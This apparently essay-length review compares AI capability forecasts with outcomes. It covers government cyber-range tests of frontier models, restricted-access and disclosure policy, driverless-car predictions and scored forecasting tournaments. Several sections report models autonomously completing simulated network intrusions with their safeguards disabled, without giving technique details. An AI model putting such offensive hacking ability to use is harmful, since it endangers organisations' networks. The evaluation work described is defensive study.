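| | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied chance of finishing | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

On these assumptions, halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, is enough to raise a model's average from that of Opus 4.6 to that of Mythos Preview. Both models finished less often than the calculation implies, probably because some steps are much harder than others and stop many attempts. Even so, an average of 16 steps was good reason to expect that one of the next few models would finish.

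Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, only 19 days before its staff began using Mythos Preview. If AISI had published the 16-step average that day, outsiders would have had between 19 days and two months of advance notice, depending on whether the early version of Mythos Preview could already finish the range. OpenAI's "High" rating also came on 5 February, so it gave the same amount of notice.

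The published trend gave a longer warning but a very inaccurate date. Going from one-hour tasks to a 20-hour task takes 4.3 doublings. Starting from mid-2025, a forecaster using AISI's eight-month doubling time would have expected models to complete a 20-hour task around May 2028. The unpublished 4.7-month doubling time would have given a date of about March 2027. Mythos Preview completed a 20-hour task in April 2026, though in fewer than half its attempts.

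This comparison is rough, because the range isn't the kind of task that AISI used to calculate the trend. AISI also gave models 40 times as many tokens on the range as on the shorter tasks, and models did better with more tokens. But Mythos Preview also beat the trend on the shorter tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six.

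AISI stated that both models substantially exceeded its previous trends, and that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. It couldn't give either model a precise horizon, because its tasks had become too easy for them, as METR's had, and because it had timed few people on the longest tasks. The older trend was fairly robust, though, since leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview would have changed the doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. So AISI's estimate of past progress was probably about right, and improvement was faster with the next two models.

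### GPT-6 Astra and a harder range

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, just under four weeks after the August warning. This was OpenAI's first "Critical" rating, and it came about seven months after its first "High" rating.

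AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges, because it could no longer tell which of the best models was better by testing them on an undefended network. It spent five months on one of them, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. This network has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

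In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost.

| | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
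| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had been releasing GPT-6 Astra since early September, so a model that could solve Zero Energy probably existed about three months before AISI published the result. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected models to take much longer to solve the range. Few organisations are better placed to forecast this, since AISI designed the test and regularly gets access to unreleased models. Sol's failures may have made the range look further from being solved than it was, although, as with ARC-AGI, a score of zero was weak evidence of how soon a model would succeed.

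Several things made Zero Energy easier than an attack on a real organisation with the same defences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range was small, and unlike most companies' networks it used no cloud services. However, AISI called its results a floor for what these models can do, because better tools or a larger budget might improve the results.

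Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC told organisations to find and fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to treat assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it saw no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow.

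### What restricted access was meant to buy

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who would get Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It wanted these organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a model that could find them.

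Anthropic said the model had already discovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and announced access for about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. People still had to confirm each flaw, tell whoever maintained the software, and get a repair written and installed, which by then took longer than finding the flaws.

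Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. At least one competitor was already close. AISI had reported in May that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Holding back one company's model therefore delayed access to these capabilities by less than Anthropic's estimate might suggest, although OpenAI could still put safeguards on the version it sold.

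For models that anyone can download, the delay is longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The new gap is at the lower end of the 4-to-10-month range that other measures give for general ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

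If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. The launch partners would then have had four to seven months from the announcement, plus the several weeks many of them had already spent using the model, and the organisations that joined in June would have had two to five months. The real delay could be longer, because Mythos Preview was so far above the earlier trend. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which AISI tested jointly with its American counterpart in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

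### Whether to hold models back

The case for restricted access depends on how quickly defenders can use the time it gives them. A company such as Mozilla can repair its browser and send users the new version quickly. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that the companies in charge of important software may have needed only a few weeks. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), also thought the restriction sounded necessary.

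Hospitals can't install software fixes quickly, because their staff first have to check that a fix won't break anything else and find a time when they can interrupt the service. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that hospitals, water companies and ports often lack the money and people to use a powerful model even if they are given access. It recommends that governments decide which defenders need help most, pay for tools that fit those defenders' systems, and send engineers to install them. Otherwise, delaying wider access to such a model may only postpone the damage. The paper compares this to China's Covid policy, which kept infections low for two years but ended in many deaths because too few elderly people were vaccinated.

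Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted access but acknowledge its drawbacks. It delays the benefits of better models and favours the organisations that get them first, which in this case were mostly large American firms. It also makes a company's claims harder to check. AISI's tests partly reduced this last problem by providing, within weeks of the model's announcement, independent evidence of what Mythos Preview could do, though one government body can try far fewer things than the public would.

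Developers also have options between full release and none. OpenAI preferred to give more defenders access to its cyber models, with fewer restrictions for those it trusted most. Anthropic moved in the same direction with Mythos Preview's successor, which it released in two versions. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 was released for general use with high-risk tasks in cybersecurity and biology blocked, and Mythos 5 was released without those blocks to a small number of trusted partners. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

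These options keep a model's general abilities available while limiting its use for attacks, but they depend on the blocks being effective. In June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release abilities like those of Mythos Preview to everyone, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

### What companies must tell governments

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, although the model's system card states that the company's safety policy did not require it. The American government had no settled process for such cases. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for companies to share models before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht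 and Phillips-Robins worry that after seeing this, a company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model might hesitate to report it unless the law requires it to.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what the main AI laws require when a company uses a model internally without releasing it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require large developers to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, they have to publish a report on a particular model only when they make it available to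 others. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But regulators receive the detailed report on a model's abilities only when the company puts the model on the market. Before that, they mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

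Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules:

- It is often unclear when internal use counts. The two state laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company but don't define the word, and the EU's AI Act exempts research without a clear boundary.
- The rules suit finished products better than models that keep changing. A company can train an internal model further every week and largely decides for itself when the changes are big enough to report.
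- Regulators can't check what they are told. The state laws require summaries, not the underlying test results, and no outside signal reveals that a secret model exists. New York will make developers register, but not list their internal models.

Mythos Preview shows how little notice quarterly reporting can give. Anthropic announced the model six weeks after its staff began using it, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the announcement. Because the summaries are confidential, an earlier one would have helped officials but not hospitals or software companies.

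Outside testers can learn more than a summary contains if they get enough time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the published figures on testing time, then checked some of its answers.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
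| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks. None of the testers in the table had that long, but the table may not be typical because companies often don't publish the figure. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra's median run of Zero Energy took almost two days. Short access can also leave testers with no result. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users, received a version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

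## Driverless cars: a capability expected years too early

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress in competition mathematics, virology and hacking, but many people expected driverless cars too early. Between 2016 and 2019, several large companies announced that such cars would be in wide use by about 2020. These announcements were false alarms, meaning forecasts that a capability will arrive soon when it is years away.

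### What the companies promised

- In August 2016, Ford announced that a car with no steering wheel or pedals would be carrying paying passengers in 2021, in high volumes. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints the press release.
- In September 2016, the president of the taxi service Lyft wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*.
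- In November 2017, General Motors (GM) told investors that big fleets of taxis without backup drivers could be in San Francisco and other cities in less than two years. TTNews' *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019* adds that GM expected to charge $1.50 a mile at first and soon $1.
- In March 2018, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars "in the next few years". Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) says these could make about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build them in the first two years of production.
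- In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, as reported in CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*.

BMW and Volvo also planned driverless cars by 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

The similar dates given by so many companies may have seemed to confirm one another, but none of the companies had yet run such a service. They also had a commercial interest in their forecasts. GM was addressing Wall Street, and Tesla had been charging $3,000 for a "Full Self-Driving Capability" option since 2016, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk on Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2019). GM had also missed such a forecast before, having promised at the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960.

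The roboticist Rodney Brooks collected company forecasts in 2017 and has checked them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks 2022), he counted 17 that were due by the end of 2021, and none had come true. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026) uses a slightly different list, on which 18 of 20 forecasts were due and still none had come true.

### What happened instead

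| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | An Uber test car has a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspends its trials |
| 2019 | Waymo starts a taxi service in Chandler, Arizona, with no driver in the car |
| Late 2021 | GM's subsidiary Cruise gives its first driverless ride in San Francisco, to an employee |
| Late 2023 | GM suspends Cruise's service, after one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian |
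| December 2024 | GM closes Cruise; Waymo operates in three cities |
| December 2025 | Waymo operates in five cities |
| September 2026 | Waymo reaches 14 cities; Tesla starts rides in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals |

GearBrain is the source for the Uber crash, Brooks for the events from 2019 to 2025, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, for the 14 cities.

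A forecast of 2019 for the first taxi ride with an empty driver's seat would have been right, but the companies were wrong about how soon such rides would be common. By October 2026, Waymo had over 4,000 cars and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). That is about 71,000 rides a day, or 7% of the million daily trips in the 2018 plan. Each car made about 18 trips a day, compared with the 50 the plan assumed.

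Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless vehicles in November 2026, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Not every registered car carries passengers, but even if all of Tesla's did, its Texas fleet would have been about 0.15% of the million driverless cars that Musk expected in 2020.

Brooks, the best-known sceptic, also made mistakes. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He conceded that by the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, but he doesn't think it fully counts, because people in a control room help the cars when they get stuck.

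Brooks also thinks that expecting driverless cars too early did harm. In the 1990s an American consortium worked on motorway lanes with equipment to guide automated cars. He believes such lanes could have been ready within a few years, but nobody worked on them once fully self-driving cars seemed imminent.

### Why demonstrations misled people

After its 2017 presentation, GM gave investors rides around San Francisco in Cruise's cars. GM's president, Dan Ammann, warned them that a commercial launch was "perhaps 10,000 times more difficult" than a demonstration drive around the block. If a system fails on a fraction p of its trips and the failures are independent, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The last column of this table uses Waymo's volume in October 2026.

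| Failure rate | Chance of a perfect 20-trip demonstration | Failures with 1,000 trips a day | Failures with 71,000 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 10 a day | 710 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 1 a day | 71 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 every two weeks |

A system that fails once in 1,000 trips looks finished in a demonstration but fails about once a day in a fleet making 1,000 trips a day. An investor who took 20 rides could hardly have distinguished it from a system a thousand times more reliable.

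*TeraSim* (2025) used simulation to test the route-planning part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and gave it perfect information about its surroundings. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, a ten-mile demonstration would still finish without a crash 96% of the time.

### Why it took so long

Some situations are too rare to show up in testing with a few cars. Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. This procedure had worked in small power outages. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. The table above assumes that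 failures are independent, so it leaves out events like this, in which hundreds of cars have the same problem at once.

Even a company whose cars were already safe would have needed years to prove it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, calculated how far cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. If p is the chance of a fatal crash per mile, then after n miles without one, a company can be 95% confident that p is below a given level when:

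(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they were as safe as people, driverless cars would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A single death would have raised that to about 435 million. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, according to GlobalSpec. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, though it criticises the statistics behind such figures.

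Regulation is harder to assess. California still required a backup driver in late 2017, although Ammann did not see the rules as an obstacle. The federal guidelines were voluntary, and Kalra suggests in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* that officials may not have known what standard to apply. But Waymo was allowed to run cars without drivers in Arizona from 2019 and was still giving very few rides there two years later, so permission was not the main obstacle in that state. Regulation has affected where companies expand, since Tesla's robotaxis are mostly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

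GM also expected driverless taxis to be cheaper than ordinary ride-hailing, which cost $2 to $3 a mile. The owner of a driverless taxi saves the driver's wages but pays for remote staff and for people to rescue stuck cars. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the state regulator's data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a car costs $1 a mile to run, each mile with a passenger costs nearly $2.

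### Better signs

The distance a car drives between failures is much better evidence of its ability than a demonstration, but outsiders have trouble getting an honest figure. Cruise admitted only after its troubles in 2023 that people had been intervening a few percent of the time. Brooks writes that companies don't advertise how often their cars need remote help, and that people believe they need it every few miles.

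Removing the safety driver is a more convincing sign, because a company that does so too early risks a disaster. Waymo removed its safety drivers in Chandler about five years before it had the San Francisco service that Brooks described. But Cruise also removed its safety drivers, and GM closed the company three years later.

Crash data come from the service itself, so they can't be used to predict the first driverless ride, but they do help to predict expansion. The first million miles were too few to show whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in those miles of the kind people would normally report to the police, while American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

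A clearer result came in 2024. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues of 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were nearly as large compared with new cars that had modern driver assistance.

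Anyone who followed these figures had roughly two years' notice of Waymo's expansion in 2026. The number of rides was another good sign, rising from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles, and Waymo reported that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. About ten years after the RAND report, the total was close to the 275 million miles in its calculation. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the record does not show how they would do elsewhere.

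### When one success is enough

Suppose that an AI system finds a proof of a theorem in one attempt out of 1,000, and that a program can check every attempt. In 1,000 independent attempts, the system has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. A driverless fleet that averages one failure per 1,000 trips has the same chance of at least one failure in a day of 1,000 trips. That failure rate of 0.1% is far too high for a taxi company, although a system that fails 99.9% of the time may still be useful to a mathematician.

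A single success is enough when attempts take few resources, failures do little harm and somebody can recognise the right answer. Searching for software flaws meets these conditions, so an AI's ability to do it matters almost as soon as it exists. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. On a network with alert defenders, one mistake that they notice could end the attack, so the attacker would need reliability closer to what a driverless taxi needs.

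Laboratory work lies in between. A person trying to grow a virus needs only one success, but each attempt can take weeks and a mistake at any step can ruin it. Prescribing medicine is more like driving, as are many of the everyday planning tasks that AI agents had not mastered in 2026. For work of this kind, the wait for reliable performance begins with the first success, and forecasters can better estimate its length from the difference between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons.

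### Whether newer models will get there faster

Driverless cars may be a poor guide to the future, because the companies that made the early promises had weaker AI. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes Tesla's bet that a system that learns the whole task of driving from data can move into new cities faster than Waymo's. Paxton sees some evidence for this in Wayve, a British company that takes a similar approach and once drove through 90 cities in 90 days.

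That drive was still a demonstration, so Tesla's own record is more relevant. The company claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, about a year and a half after its first robotaxi rides, while Waymo's first 10 million took ten years. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor on board. In Dallas, its second-busiest city for unsupervised driving, the cars had covered 608,130 miles without a safety monitor by mid-October. Average human drivers would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, so it is too short to show whether Tesla's cars are safer.

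The argument is stronger for AI that works only on a computer. A company can run a software agent through a million test tasks without waiting for a fleet of cars to cover the miles, and the agent can often check its work and undo a mistake before it causes harm. General models also improve at many tasks at once, so a company doesn't have to spend a decade on each.

The evidence so far is mixed. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that agents could complete half the time grew much faster during 2026 than the length they could complete 80% of the time. Frequent new versions also make reliability harder to establish, since a new model may fail in situations the old one handled well.

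## Many forecasts scored together

Companies promised driverless cars by about 2020, which was years too early, while the forecasters who expected AI to match a team of virologists only after 2030 were years too late. Cases like these can't show which mistake is more common, because people mostly retell the surprising ones. They are less likely to repeat an accurate forecast, such as one that a group of forecasters made around the end of 2024, predicting that the best score on FrontierMath would be 40% a year later. The actual score was 40.7%.

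Failed predictions of very fast progress are easy to forget too. *2025 in AI predictions* checks some public statements about that year. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, but no model did.

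A fairer test is to record a set of forecasts before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them. Several groups have done this since 2022.

### Three years ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

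Four of these were about AI benchmarks and contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
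| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, as Steinhardt's forecasters had a year earlier. The experts did better on all four questions. Their lead totals 6.0 bits, the unit used in Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky, so an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts about 65 times as much. That calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, but all four happened because language models improved faster than most people expected. If the observer counts them as a single surprise of average size, the factor is only about three.

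The experts may also have done better because people tend to expect a lot from their own field. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

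### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to make forecasts for 2025. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the participants as fairly junior and unusually confident about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

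The first four columns of this table come from Epoch AI. The last column is the gain implied by the median forecast divided by the actual gain, both measured from the scores after OpenAI announced o3.

| Benchmark | Before and after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60, 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to Python software | 55%, 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
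| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a model starts with and 1 is the standard set by human experts.)

Epoch AI calls the forecasts mostly right, except for Cybench. But the last column shows that the SWE-bench Verified forecast, though only seven points too high, implied nearly twice the improvement that took place. In Epoch AI's own tests, all models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve all of those and a few more to score 88%.

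The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors nearly cancelled in the combined median.

Still, the forecasters judged their own uncertainty well. About a third of them gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained it. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70%. Some respondents had expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, and others had thought the test was hard without looking at its trend.

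The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, did worse over a similar period. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed.

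A reader of the report pointed out that the set had just 15 problems, so the apparent error of several years was a difference of about three problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% means about two. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved only one problem, but they had not all solved the same one, and together they had solved three. The best single score therefore understated what models could already do, as it did on FrontierMath.

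AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, entries closed on 25 January. The forecasts run to the end of December, so nobody can score them fully before then.

### Money, risk and everyday tasks

The AI Digest forecasters did worse when there was no benchmark to follow. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the right answer. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

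They also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating to "High" during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help beginners. But the question was about a company's decision, and OpenAI first applied the rating as a precaution, so forecasters could have lost points even if they were right to doubt that beginners would get much help.

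Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, has tried to forecast more ordinary work. In January 2026 she published ten predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five categories she chose an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Her verdicts appeared in the newsletter on 13 August.

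| | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
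| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her conclusion depends more on how early and how decisively AI completed some of the tasks, especially in mathematics, than on how many it completed. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four easier tasks and one harder one by December. By August it had managed about three easier ones and perhaps one harder one, which is consistent with her predictions.

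Cotra also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, whose scores sometimes differed. In one case, they differed on whether an AI agent had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Cotra leaned towards the view that this hadn't happened.

Cotra was surer that AI could not yet organise a wedding, because people would pay for an AI that could and she would have heard about it. She attributes this to poor reliability and judgement, which also kept driverless cars off the roads for years. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A list of messier jobs might have shown slower progress.

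### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI fully automates programming in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for a 2021 post predicting the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said of that post, "He got it all right," but listed exceptions. In late 2022, the United States restricted chip exports to China, which Kokotajlo had expected in 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which he had expected in 2025.

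One successful post isn't enough to tell skill from luck, since many people write about the future of AI and readers return to whoever turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, AI 2027, contained enough numbers to grade. The organisation's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. Overall, it estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

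If that pace continued, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would stretch to 32, moving full automation of programming to the end of 2027. The events that the story places in 2027 would then last until mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power to slow, and its adjusted dates run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The AI Futures Project averaged within categories first so that these wouldn't dominate. Giving every prediction equal weight gives 75%. The original graph of the time horizon for programming contained an error, and the corrected curve was lower. Actual growth was only 66% as fast as the original curve predicted, but slightly faster than the corrected one. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the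 $18 billion in the story.

The story assumes that AI will speed up AI research. The size of this speed-up is one of the most important quantities and among the hardest to grade, because nobody has measured it well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the speed-up in programming at twofold, after considering a METR study that found 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged fourfold. The AI Futures Project marked its own 2025 prediction as too fast mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

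Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It would therefore be unfair to treat the story as the joint forecast of everyone who wrote it. They also accepted that such a detailed story was less likely to come true than a vague one.

### Trend lines against judgement

The 2022 tournament compared its participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's answers was much better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

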